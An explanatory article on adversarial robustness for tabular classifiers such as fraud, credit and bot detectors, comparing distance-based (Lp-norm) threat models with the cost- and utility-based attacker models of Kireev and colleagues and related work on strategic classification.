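# Cost- and Utility-Aware Threat Models versus Lp-Norm Robustness for Tabular and Security Data

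## What is a norm-bounded attacker, and how did it reach tabular data?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep making correct decisions when someone alters its inputs to cause a wrong one. Most research on it concerns images and text. Fraud detectors, credit scorers and bot detectors instead work on tabular data, which consists of rows whose columns, called features, differ in type, unit and meaning, such as income, card type and account age. Defending such a system requires a threat model, which states what the attacker can change and by how much. Some threat models limit the attacker by the mathematical distance between the original row and the altered row. Others limit the attacker by what the alteration costs and what a success is worth. Most of the literature uses distance-based models, and cost-based models build on many of the same methods.

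### A fraud detector and its attacker

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) illustrates the problem with a card transaction that has four features: an amount of $267, a Visa card, a recipient email address at epfl.ch and a billing country of Italy. The paper's example detector flags the transaction as fraud, but lets it through if only the email domain changes to gmail.com.

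The classifier computes a score f(x) between 0 and 1 for the row x, which can be read as its estimate of the probability that the row is fraud. It flags any row that scores above a threshold, here 1/2. If the original row scores 0.8 and the altered row scores 0.4, the fraudster has avoided being flagged without changing the classifier. An evasion attack changes an input at decision time so that a trained classifier outputs the class the attacker wants. The changed input is called an adversarial example.

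Some altered rows could not exist in reality, such as one with a transaction amount that isn't positive. Kireev and colleagues therefore confine the attacker to a feasible set F(x, y), which contains the realistic inputs that the attacker can produce by changing a row x with true label y.

### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose a simpler detector reads three numbers: the amount in dollars, the age of the account in days and the count of earlier purchases. An attacker changes (267, 40, 6) to (264, 44, 6). The difference between the two rows is (−3, 4, 0), and there are four common ways to measure its size.

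| Measure | What it does | Value for (−3, 4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | counts the changed features | 2 |
| L1 | adds up the sizes of the changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 | takes the straight-line length | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| L-infinity | takes the largest single change | 4 |

The last three belong to one family, the Lp norms. For a difference δ and a number p of at least 1, the norm ‖δ‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |δ_i|^p over all features, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a vector must double its norm, and doubling (−3, 4, 0) leaves the number of changed features at two.

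A norm-bounded attacker may make any change whose norm is at most a fixed limit ε. With ε = 5, the attacker can make the change above under L2 or L-infinity, but not under L1. The norm also determines how changes to several features combine. Under L-infinity, the attacker can change all three features by 5 at once, whereas under L1 the sizes of the three changes can add up to at most 5. L2 and L-infinity are the most popular choices, according to Kireev and colleagues.

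### The attack and the training method built on it

The attacker looks for the worst permitted change. In its standard form the problem reads:

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over x′ in F(x, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the true label. For a row whose true label is fraud, a common choice is −ln f(x), which gives a loss of about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and about 0.92 for a score of 0.4. The attacker only cares about the decision, but maximises the loss because the decision jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a search procedure has no slope to follow.

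For neural networks, attackers usually raise the loss with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the version that later work treats as standard. PGD starts at or near the original input and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. It then moves every feature a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the permitted region, PGD projects it back to the nearest point inside, then repeats the process. It is called "descent" because raising the loss lowers its negative. Under L-infinity, the projection is clipping. If ε = 4 and an account age began at 40, a step to 46 is clipped to 44. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a related one-step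 attack, the fast gradient sign method.

PGD requires a model with gradients and an attacker who can compute them, called a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. Decision trees, which are common on tabular data, have no useful gradient, so PGD does not apply to them directly.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted change. Mądry and colleagues tested it by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs.

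In adversarial training, the defender runs the attack against the current model on each batch of training examples, then updates the model on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Formally, the defender picks the model parameters θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss an attacker can cause within the permitted set S. The best networks Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept more than 89% accuracy on the digits and 46% on the photographs against the strongest attacks in their tests.

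The choice of S matters because this method offers no guarantee against changes outside it. If the worst-case loss is small, no change inside S fools the model. But a fraud detector could solve the training problem perfectly and remain vulnerable to a fraudster whose preferred change the defender left out of S.

PGD changes numbers by fractional amounts, so a categorical feature such as card type must first be encoded as numbers. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others, so that Visa becomes (1, 0) and MasterCard (0, 1). Switching from one category to another gives an L1 distance of 2 and an L-infinity distance of 1, however many categories there are. The L0 count on the encoded row is 2, although the attacker changed only one feature. A gradient step can also produce a value like (0.3, 0.7), which describes no card. In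 *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) include strictly binary one-hot fields among the conditions for a realistic tabular attack.

### The first attackers had prices

Attack models based on costs came before those based on distances. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In their model, each change to a feature has a cost, the cost of an altered email is the sum over its changes, and the adversary earns a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through. The adversary finds the cheapest set of changes that makes the filter accept the message, and makes them only if they cost less than that amount.

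They tried this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter was naive Bayes, which weighs each word as separate evidence. In the simplest scenario, the spammer could only add words. Each word had a cost of 1 and each message a gain of 20, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a loss. The filter missed between 94 and 165 spam messages without tampering, depending on how heavily the experimenters penalised blocking legitimate mail, and missed all 481 with tampering. A second filter, which Dalvi and colleagues built to allow for the adversary's best strategy, missed between 93 and 164 despite the tampering, almost the same as the first filter missed without it.

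In another scenario, where the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 to 414 messages and the adversary-aware one missed 164 to 229. These results generously assume that each side knows all of the other's costs and gains. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with almost the same title, calls the work pioneering and describes the equivalent behaviour in fraud, where criminals who learn that one huge transaction attracts attention start making smaller ones more often.

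Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers rarely know the classifier. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, can send test messages, and wants the cheapest message that gets through. The cost of that message is what they call the minimal adversarial cost. For the cost itself they used

a(x) = Σ a_i |x_i − x_i^a|

where x^a is the message the spammer would ideally send and a_i is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement, for example, should cost the spammer more than removing most other words. They saw the same trade-off in card fraud, where giving up certain purchases lowers the risk of detection and lowers the reward as well.

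This formula is an L1 distance with a weight on each feature, and if all the weights equal 1 it is the plain L1 norm. So a norm can itself be a cost function, with a particular and rather rigid set of weights. The weights also affect what the attacker does. For a linear classifier with continuous features, Lowd and Meek showed that the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most influence on the score per unit of cost.

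Their experiment used filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, with a uniform cost of 1 for each word added or obscured. In more than half of the runs the attacker came within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and in the worst run its cost was 50% above the minimum. The median number of altered words was between 10 and 34, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. The attacker needed many test messages, with medians from about 9,000 to 261,000. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered, 16.3% for one filter and 27.6% for the other. Still, the study showed that an attacker could get close to the lowest cost without inside knowledge. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to a wider family of classifiers and considered general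 Lp distances as costs, so norms were already in use as one way to measure an attacker's cost.

### How images changed the question

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues examined whether image classifiers behave smoothly, giving nearly identical pictures the same label. For each picture, they searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that produced a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. On AlexNet, an image classifier, the average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065, too small to see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

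These changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does, even when the noise is much larger. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

For images, a norm is a sensible limit. Pixels all have the same meaning and range, so it is fair to add up changes across them. As Szegedy and colleagues argued, a change too small to see does not normally alter what the picture shows, so a small ε keeps the change hidden and the label correct. There was no obvious reason to assign prices to changes. Mądry and colleagues chose the L-infinity limit to capture whether two images look alike, and left better measures of perceptual similarity to future research.

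According to Kireev and colleagues, researchers largely abandoned the cost formulation in favour of distances after these findings. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example by how small the norm of the change is.

### From pixels to rows

Researchers then applied the same definition to tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the most common definition of an adversarial example comes from image data, and they credit a 2019 workshop paper by Ballet and colleagues with first drawing attention to the weakness of tabular models. In their own example, a fraud detector changes its verdict when a transaction goes from 100 to 101 euros, a small change like those used in attacks on images.

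Researchers had to adapt norm-bounded attacks to tabular data. Ballet and colleagues let the attacker move unimportant features further than important ones, judging importance by correlation with the label. Levy and colleagues mapped rows into a continuous space, ran PGD there and mapped the results back. Kireev and colleagues point out that neither method could guarantee a feasible row. Researchers working on decision trees often gave each feature its own limit, in some cases through the L-infinity norm. All of this work still limited the attacker by some form of closeness between two rows. Work on images had given researchers no reason to ask whether closeness is what limits a fraudster.

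Three public datasets recur in the experiments that test it. IEEE-CIS holds about 600,000 card transactions, each labelled fraudulent or benign. Kireev and colleagues let their attacker change the card type, the email domain and the device type. HomeCredit describes about 300,000 applicants for home loans, and the task is to predict who will default. The attacker can change 28 of the 33 features they used. TwitterBot has about 3,400 Twitter accounts that belong either to people or to bots. Its features are all numeric and include the account's age and its numbers of likes and retweets, which a bot operator can buy on darknet markets.

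## Why might a norm misdescribe the attacker of a fraud or credit model?

A norm-bounded attacker can make any change up to a fixed size. This describes a real attacker well if reviewers catch large changes and changes of equal size take roughly equal effort. Kireev and colleagues argue that neither condition holds for fraud and credit models. They also object that most defences treat every successful attack as equally valuable, and argue that an attack can do harm even when the altered row no longer belongs to its original class. These claims are independent, and some are stronger than others.

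### Which changes are imperceptible?

Kireev and colleagues imagine a fraud detector that reads only the transaction amount and the device. Someone comparing the original and altered rows would notice a change from $200 to $201 or from an Android phone to an iPhone, but someone who saw only the altered row would not, because both new values are ordinary. As Ballet, Renard and colleagues point out in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), most people can tell whether a picture looks altered, but judging a row of loan data takes expert knowledge.

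A norm also needs a common scale for features that don't naturally share one. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular models, rescales each numeric feature to run from 0 to 1 and one-hot encodes the categories. On that scale, moving a transaction amount from the lowest value in the data to the highest gives an L1 distance of 1, while switching from Android to iPhone gives 2 because it changes two one-hot columns, which has nothing to do with fraud.

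A small distance can also correspond to a large difference in meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". The L0 distance is only 1 because one feature changed, but the applicant is now a much worse risk and the lender would be right to refuse.

Norms have this problem on images too. Ballet and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, which showed that two pictures can look alike to a person but be far apart in Lp distance, for example when one is a rotated copy of the other. Pictures with different content can also be close. Ballet and colleagues argue that these flaws matter less on tabular data because nobody can manipulate a table in the same way. Their argument covers rotation, but the employment example shows that rows with different meanings can still be close.

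Researchers have defined imperceptibility for tabular data in several ways, but it is harder to show that any of these definitions matches what a reviewer would notice.

### Weighting features by what an expert would check

Ballet and colleagues consider a bank customer who puts false information on a loan application. A model makes the first decision, but an expert may look at the application afterwards. The expert will probably check income and age more carefully than the number of pets, so the customer should leave income alone and lie about the pets. They therefore multiply the change in each feature by a weight before taking the norm:

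perceptibility = ‖(v₁r₁, v₂r₂, …)‖_p

Here r_i is the change in feature i and v_i is its importance to the expert. If income has a weight of 0.9 and the number of pets has a weight of 0.1, the attacker can change the number of pets nine times as much as income, on the rescaled features, for the same perceptibility.

Correlation with the label stands in for the expert's judgement. The attack, LowProFool, repeatedly adjusts the row to lower the model's loss for the class the attacker wants plus a constant times the weighted norm. After each step, it clips every feature to the range found in the data. At the end, it returns the successful version with the lowest weighted norm.

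They tested LowProFool on neural networks trained on four credit datasets and compared it with DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the smallest L2 change that crosses the model's decision boundary. DeepFool succeeded about 100% of the time. LowProFool succeeded almost 95% of the time, and 86% of the time on its worst dataset. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's in L2, but consistently smaller in the weighted norm, where they were about 60% as large on a dataset of credit card defaults.

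The two measures rank the same attacks in opposite orders, so a defender who sets a tight L2 limit could exclude the changes that an expert is least likely to check. This result is useful, but LowProFool was bound to do well on the quantity it minimises, and no expert looked at the altered rows.

On the Australian Credit dataset, the average change to a row, measured in the weighted norm, was four times the average distance between an applicant and the nearest other applicant, so the altered rows were not close to the originals. The experiments also left out every categorical feature without a natural order. Doing the same with the IEEE-CIS fraud data would remove all three features that the attacker can change.

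### What TabAttackBench measured

He and colleagues ran five attacks from image research against four kinds of model on eleven datasets. Three of the attacks work within an L-infinity limit: PGD, the one-step fast gradient sign method, and a repeated version of it called BIM. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead look for changes with a small L2 norm. For each attack, they recorded the success rate and four measures of imperceptibility:

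- the L2 distance between the original and altered rows
- the share of features changed
- the share of altered rows that a statistical test marks as outliers
- the size of each change relative to the normal spread of that feature.

The L-infinity attacks generally fooled the models more reliably, but the two L2 attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, stayed closer to the original data. On Adult, a census dataset, Carlini–Wagner moved rows by an average L2 distance of at most 0.13 and DeepFool by 0.30 to 0.41. The L-infinity attacks typically moved them by 0.64 to 1.96, and PGD reached 4.42 against one model. On COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, every row altered by an L-infinity attack was an outlier, compared with 6% to 9% of those altered by Carlini–Wagner and 22% to 51% of those altered by DeepFool.

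These distances partly reflect the limits set on the attacks. To compare imperceptibility, He and colleagues gave the L-infinity attacks a limit of 0.3, the value at which success most often stopped improving. On features that run from 0 to 1, this lets the attacker move every numeric feature by up to 30% of its range at once. If incomes in the data run from $0 to $100,000, that allows a change of $30,000, which few people would call small.

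To compare the attacks, they combined the four measures into one score, where a lower score means a less noticeable change. They used random noise to set the boundaries between effective and ineffective attacks, and between perceptible and imperceptible ones. Most DeepFool results were both effective and imperceptible. The L-infinity attacks were effective but perceptible. Some of the Carlini–Wagner rows fooled the model, while the rest changed little and failed.

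A single low measure can make the combined score misleadingly low, because the score is a harmonic mean, which always lies close to its smallest input. Low values here mean that the change is hard to notice. If a row scores 0.6 on three measures and 0.01 on the fourth, its harmonic mean is about 0.04, far below the boundary of 0.181. The row therefore counts as imperceptible, although three of the four measures indicate a noticeable change.

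The results for categorical features matter more for fraud. Against neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, every attack except PGD left the categorical columns almost untouched, changing at most about 1% of them. An attack that did this on IEEE-CIS would miss nearly everything the fraudster can do. PGD changed about half of the categorical columns. Adult has eight categorical features spread over 99 columns, and switching a feature from one category to another changes two columns, so switching all eight would change only 16. Many of the rows PGD produced must therefore contain values that correspond to no category.

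He et al. acknowledge that one-hot encoding distorts the share of features changed, and suggest trying Gower's distance, which handles numeric and categorical features together. In its usual form, it scores each feature's difference on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. Using it would remove the distortion from encoding, but a new card would still count as much as a new device.

All four measures are formulas, and no human judge checked them. When TabularBench, a benchmark of defences for tabular models, adopted L2 in 2024, nobody had compared any tabular distance with human judgement. Without a validated alternative, L2 is a reasonable convention for comparing models, but that is weak evidence that it captures what a reviewer would notice.

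### Does the attacker need to hide?

Even a perfect measure of how perceptible a change is would be irrelevant if nobody can see the change. Kireev and colleagues consider a fraudster who evades the detector by changing a transaction from $200 to $2,000. The change would be obvious to anyone who had both rows, but the bank receives only the second. A reviewer can therefore notice that the submitted row is odd, but not how far it has moved from the original.

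An altered row that looks odd can expose the attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe an applicant who slightly raises the stated income, so that it no longer fits the employment status or declared expenses. The change is small in any norm, but a manual or automated check could still flag it. Judging by titles and abstracts, 23 of the 53 studies in the review focus on whether an attacker could really produce the altered row, and only one, by Ballet and colleagues, focuses on whether it would look plausible to an expert.

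Kireev and colleagues would handle the risk of detection by having the attacker estimate the probability of getting caught and subtract the expected loss from the gain. If the fraudster in the earlier example can get the $267 transaction past the detector by spending $0.30, the profit is $266.70 with no other checks. If reviewers stop one such transaction in ten, the expected gain falls to $240.30 and the expected profit to $240. If they stop six in ten, the expected profit is still $106.50. With no further penalty for getting caught, review would deter this fraudster only if it stopped about 99.9% of attempts.

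This is more realistic than a fixed limit on distance, because a fraudster may accept a noticeable change if the reward is high enough. But it still requires measuring how noticeable a change is, because some altered rows look stranger than others and the attacker needs a probability of detection for each one. Kireev and colleagues suggest only that public statistics could help estimate this probability, and none of their experiments includes a cost for detection.

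### The price of a change

The strongest objection to norms is that they don't account for the effort each change takes. For IEEE-CIS, Kireev and colleagues assume that changing the device type costs $0.10, because software can do it easily. A new email domain costs $0.20, because registering an address usually takes some manual work. A different type of card costs $20, roughly the price on US darknet markets when they wrote. These estimates are hypothetical, but they show how widely the cost of changing a single feature can vary, which a norm ignores.

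All three features are categorical, so after one-hot encoding every single switch has the same size in a given norm.

| Change | Cost | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | $0.10 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Email | $0.20 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Card | $20.00 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Device and email | $0.30 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Device and card | $20.10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Email and card | $20.20 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
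| All three | $20.30 | 6 | 2.45 | 1 |

With an L1 limit of 2, the attacker can spend $20 on a new card but can't spend 30 cents to change both the device and the email address. A limit of 4 allows the 30-cent change, but it also lets the attacker combine a new card with a new device or email address. No L1 or L2 limit allows the cheap pair and excludes the card. L-infinity gives every combination a value of 1, so a limit below 1 rules out every switch and a limit of 1 or more allows them all. A budget of $1 allows the cheap changes and excludes any that include a new card.

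The wrong limit can hurt the defender in two ways. If it excludes the cheap pair, the defender never prepares for an attack that almost any fraudster could afford. If it includes the card, the defender trains the model to rely less on card type and gives up some accuracy to stop an attack that would make no sense for a single $15 purchase.

The argument doesn't depend on precise prices. The card costs about 67 times as much as the cheap pair, so a tenfold error in either price wouldn't change which costs more.

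### Norms with prices built in

A good reply to the price objection is that a defender can rescale the features. If the defender multiplies the device columns by 0.05, the email columns by 0.10 and the card columns by 10, the L1 distances for a switch become $0.10, $0.20 and $20, because each switch changes two columns. The distance for any combination then equals its cost. Lowd and Meek used this kind of cost function. Kireev and colleagues use much the same construction when training their models, and they describe their framework as including distances. They treat the importance weights used by Ballet and colleagues as a special case in which a feature's importance determines the cost of changing it.

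The objection is therefore to norms whose weights come from the encoding instead of from the attacker's circumstances. Setting the right weights requires knowing what each change costs the attacker. The choice of norm still matters after rescaling, because under L-infinity the total cost is that of the most expensive change alone, so the attacker could make all the cheaper changes at no extra cost.

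A norm gives a change and its reverse the same size, so rescaling features can't make an increase cost more than a decrease. A loan applicant might need a forged payslip to overstate income but nothing to understate it. Kireev and colleagues allow a separate cost for each direction. In practice, this will often make little difference. If a higher income always helps an application, no attacker will want to lower it, so an incorrect cost for doing so is harmless. Separate costs matter for features that an attacker might want to raise in some rows and lower in others.

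The cost of changing a feature can also depend on its starting value. In Kireev and colleagues' model of credit-score manipulation, raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, though the first increase is five times as large. A fixed weight on the feature can't reproduce this, but taking a suitable logarithm of the feature before measuring distance can.

A defender who uses a norm still has to make estimates because, as Kireev and colleagues note, choosing the limit ε also depends on domain knowledge. A fraud team can at least discuss a budget in dollars and compare it with market prices, but it is hard to see how they would decide whether an L1 distance of 2 is within a fraudster's means.

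### Successes of different value

Robustness tests usually report robust accuracy, the share of rows on which the model withstands the attack. Suppose a bank tests two detectors on 100 fraudulent transactions, 90 for $200 and 10 for $2,000. The first detector misses ten of the small ones, and the second misses all ten of the large ones. Both have a robust accuracy of 90%, but the first lets through $2,000 of fraud and the second $20,000. Kireev and colleagues know of only one earlier defence, by Zhang and Evans, that doesn't treat all adversarial examples as equally important.

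This criticism is sound, but it applies to any threat model that sets one limit for every row, whether or not it uses a norm. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dollar budget for every transaction has the same defect, since real fraudsters will spend more to get a larger payment through. A defender could also keep the norm and set a higher limit for rows with more at stake. Using a single limit matters most where the stakes vary widely, as they do with card payments and loans.

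### Changes that alter the true class

Keeping a change to an image small in norm also keeps the image's original label correct. Kireev and colleagues don't require an altered row to keep its true class, because they consider any attack a threat if the attacker can produce the altered row, afford it and get the desired decision.

Fraud detection mostly doesn't need a norm to preserve the label, because the label describes what the person did. A thief paying with a stolen card can change the phone, the email address and every other available feature by any amount, and the payment is still theft.

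Credit is harder because the label is whether the applicant will repay, and some changes affect that. Borrowing a friend's car to appear wealthier doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay, but finding a better-paid job may well do so. The HomeCredit costs in Kireev and colleagues set a single price of $1,000 for changing features such as education, whether the applicant forges documents or permanently changes status. Adversarial training gives the altered row its old label in both cases, so a lender who trains on such rows will teach the model to reject some people who have become good borrowers.

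## How are an attacker's costs and gains written down?

Kireev and colleagues define two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget for every row, while a utility-bounded attacker spends more on rows that bring a larger gain. Both definitions use a cost function c(x, x′), which gives the cost of changing row x into row x′. This cost is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise.

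### One budget for every row

A cost-bounded attacker with budget ε looks for a feasible row that the classifier gets wrong and that costs at most ε to produce:

maximise 1[D(x′) ≠ y] over x′ in F(x, y), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε

D(x′) is the classifier's decision on the altered row, and y is the true label. 1[D(x′) ≠ y] equals 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The problem is the same as the norm-bounded one, except that cost replaces distance. As before, the attacker can maximise the loss instead when the search needs a gradient.

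The spammers modelled in 2004 and 2005 looked for the cheapest evasion, whereas a cost-bounded attacker accepts any evasion within a budget ε. Whether this attacker can succeed on a row x still depends on the minimal evasion cost m(x), which is the cost of the cheapest feasible change that makes the classifier err on x. The attacker can succeed exactly when m(x) ≤ ε. Kireev and colleagues use a fixed budget because it lets them reuse training methods developed for norms.

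### A budget that depends on the gain

The gain g(x′) is what the attacker receives if the altered row gets through, and the utility is the gain minus the cost. A utility-bounded attacker acts only if the utility reaches a margin τ, which is zero for someone willing to break even:

maximise 1[D(x′) ≠ y] over x′ in F(x, y), subject to g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

Kireev and colleagues assume that the attacker can test a row on the classifier before deciding whether to use it, so the formula has no term for failed attempts.

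Now suppose that nothing the attacker changes affects the gain, so that g(x′) = g(x). The constraint becomes

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

and moving the terms around gives

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

The right-hand side depends only on the original row, so it acts as that row's budget, ε(x) = g(x) − τ. A utility-bounded attacker is therefore a cost-bounded attacker with a separate budget for each row, and can succeed on x exactly when m(x) ≤ g(x) − τ.

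For example, suppose a detector flags two fraudulent transactions, one for $25 and one for $2,000. In both cases, the fraudster can only get through by using a different type of card, which costs $20. The fraudster wants a profit of at least $10.

| | $25 transaction | $2,000 transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, g(x) − τ | $15 | $1,990 |
| Profit after buying the card | $5 | $1,980 |
| Does the utility-bounded attacker buy it? | No | Yes |
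| Does a fixed $10 budget cover it? | No | No |
| Does a fixed $30 budget cover it? | Yes | Yes |

A fixed budget of $10 excludes an attack that would earn the fraudster $1,980. A fixed budget of $30 includes that attack, but also includes buying a $20 card to make a $25 payment, which isn't worth this fraudster's time. No fixed budget can include the first attack and exclude the second, because the card costs $20 in both. On the IEEE-CIS fraud data, a $30 budget is effectively unlimited, because changing all three features costs only $20.30.

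Raising the margin lowers every budget by the same amount, which matters most when the gain is small. With a margin of $100, the fraudster ignores the $25 transaction but can still spend up to $1,900 on the other. A defender who assumes a high margin therefore concentrates on the most valuable rows.

Kireev and colleagues also describe an attacker who maximises utility within a fixed budget. This attacker would rather get $2,000 than $25, but won't spend more than ε on either. If changing a row doesn't alter the gain, the most profitable evasion is the cheapest one, so this attacker succeeds on the same rows as a cost-bounded attacker, except where the cheapest evasion costs at least as much as it earns. In preliminary experiments, the results for the two attackers differed only marginally.

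### Pricing a loan application

To make the cost function manageable, Kireev and colleagues assume that costs are additive, as the early spam models did:

c(x, x′) = Σ c_i(x_i, x_i′)

The features in HomeCredit, the dataset of home-loan applications, are sorted into six groups. The prices are illustrative, although the price for phones comes from darknet markets.

| What the applicant changes | Price |
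|---|---|
| Trivial details, such as the day or hour of the application | $0.10 each |
| Stated income | $1 for each extra $1 |
| Phone details, by buying a SIM card | $10 each |
| Documents that can change temporarily, such as car ownership | $100 each |
| Education, family status or whether the applicant has children | $1,000 each |
| Credit scores from outside agencies | $10,000 per operation |

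An applicant who picks a different hour, buys a SIM card, borrows a car and forges a diploma spends $1,110.10.

The last group needs a formula because credit scores get harder to raise as they approach the maximum. Kireev and colleagues base it on credit piggybacking, in which someone with good credit shares it with another person for a fee. They assume that the donor has a perfect score of 1 and that each operation replaces the applicant's score with the average of the two. A score of x becomes (x + 1)/2, which halves its distance from 1. After n operations the distance is (1 − x)/2ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − x′, solving for n and multiplying by the price C of one operation gives

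c(x, x′) = C log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′))

With C = $10,000, raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one operation and costs $10,000. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.875 takes two operations and costs $20,000. No amount of money can raise it to 1. The formula also gives a price of about $3,200 for raising the score from 0.5 to 0.6, although that is about a third of an operation and operations can't be divided. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the model isn't fully realistic, because they don't know how the agencies compute their scores.

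These prices are small compared with the gain, which Kireev and colleagues set equal to the loan amount. Changing every feature with a flat price costs $4,340.50 in total. An applicant for a $500,000 loan who wants a profit of $10,000 has a budget of $490,000, so the costs hardly limit the attack. Using the whole loan as the gain also assumes the applicant never repays any of it. Someone who intends to repay gains only the use of the money and would have a much smaller budget.

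Costs and gains must also be in the same units. For TwitterBot, Kireev and colleagues measure the cost of changes in dollars but use the number of followers as the gain. Subtracting the cost from the gain implicitly values each follower at $1.

### What additive costs leave out

Adding up the prices assumes that the attacker pays for each change separately. Six of the $100 features in HomeCredit record whether the applicant's registered, home and work addresses are in different regions or cities. One false registered address could change four of them, so under the additive model the attacker would pay $400 for what may be a single forged document.

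Additive costs also don't capture which changes can occur together. For example, if a person's registered address and workplace are both in the same region as their home, they must be in the same region as each other. If a model assigns independent costs to these three same-region features, the attacker can choose an impossible combination unless the feasible set excludes it.

These cost models also don't account for attackers reusing what they buy. If a fraudster makes ten payments with a $20 card before the bank blocks it, the card costs $2 per payment. Treating each row as a separate attack overstates the cost, so the defender underestimates how many attacks are worthwhile. The defender can instead use the lowest plausible price. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender doesn't need exact costs, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with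 higher costs.

The piggybacking formula only makes sense for increases, since lowering a score from 0.75 to 0.5 would cost −$10,000. Kireev and colleagues take the absolute value when they train models, so the same decrease costs $10,000. An asymmetric cost function could make the decrease free instead. Separate prices for increases and decreases still don't capture fixed expenses, such as paying a forger the same amount for any false income.

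### People who respond to a published rule

Research on strategic classification uses similar formulas for people who may not be attackers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict academic success. Parents who know this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

The model is a game with two players. The first, called Jury, publishes a classifier that outputs 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The second, called Contestant, sees the rule and changes x to whichever x′ gives the highest value of

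f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f is the published classifier. Moving from −1 to 1 is worth 2, so a rejected person changes something only if acceptance costs less than 2. Anyone whom the rule already accepts does nothing. Apart from what happens when the cost is exactly 2, this is a utility-bounded attacker with a gain of 2 and a margin of zero. Since the gain is the same for everyone, it is also a cost-bounded attacker with a single fixed budget.

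The defender's best response differs from the one in fraud detection because deserving applicants can adapt too. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes that originally had at least 100 books, and each book costs 0.05 on the scale where acceptance is worth 2. A family will buy at most 39 books, because 40 would cost as much as acceptance is worth. The school can therefore require 139 books. Families with 100 will buy the other 39, and families with 99 won't buy the 40 they would need. The school makes the right decisions, but some deserving families have to buy useless books. A fraud team can't normally rely on honest customers to change their cards or devices to satisfy a detector.

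The cost of changing how many books someone owns is highly asymmetric, because buying books costs money and getting rid of them is free. Hardt and colleagues extend this to several features with a linear cost, max{0, Σ α_i(x_i′ − x_i)}, where α_i is the cost of raising feature i by one unit. This differs from adding up a separate cost for each feature, because a decrease in one feature can offset an increase in another. Someone who gives up $100 of one thing and acquires $100 of another has a total cost of zero. That could describe a trade, but not a fraudster who has to buy a new card and can't sell the old one.

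The form of the cost function also affects how hard the defender's problem is. The linear cost belongs to a wider family for which Hardt and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For general cost functions, they proved that even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

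Later work has mostly kept the gain the same for everyone. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), a person's utility is the change in the decision minus a weighted cost. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) uses the increase in the probability of acceptance minus the cost, and assumes everyone has the means to take every action. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) also has a fixed gain from acceptance, but includes a loss for people the institution accepts by mistake. This could describe a borrower who can't repay a loan.

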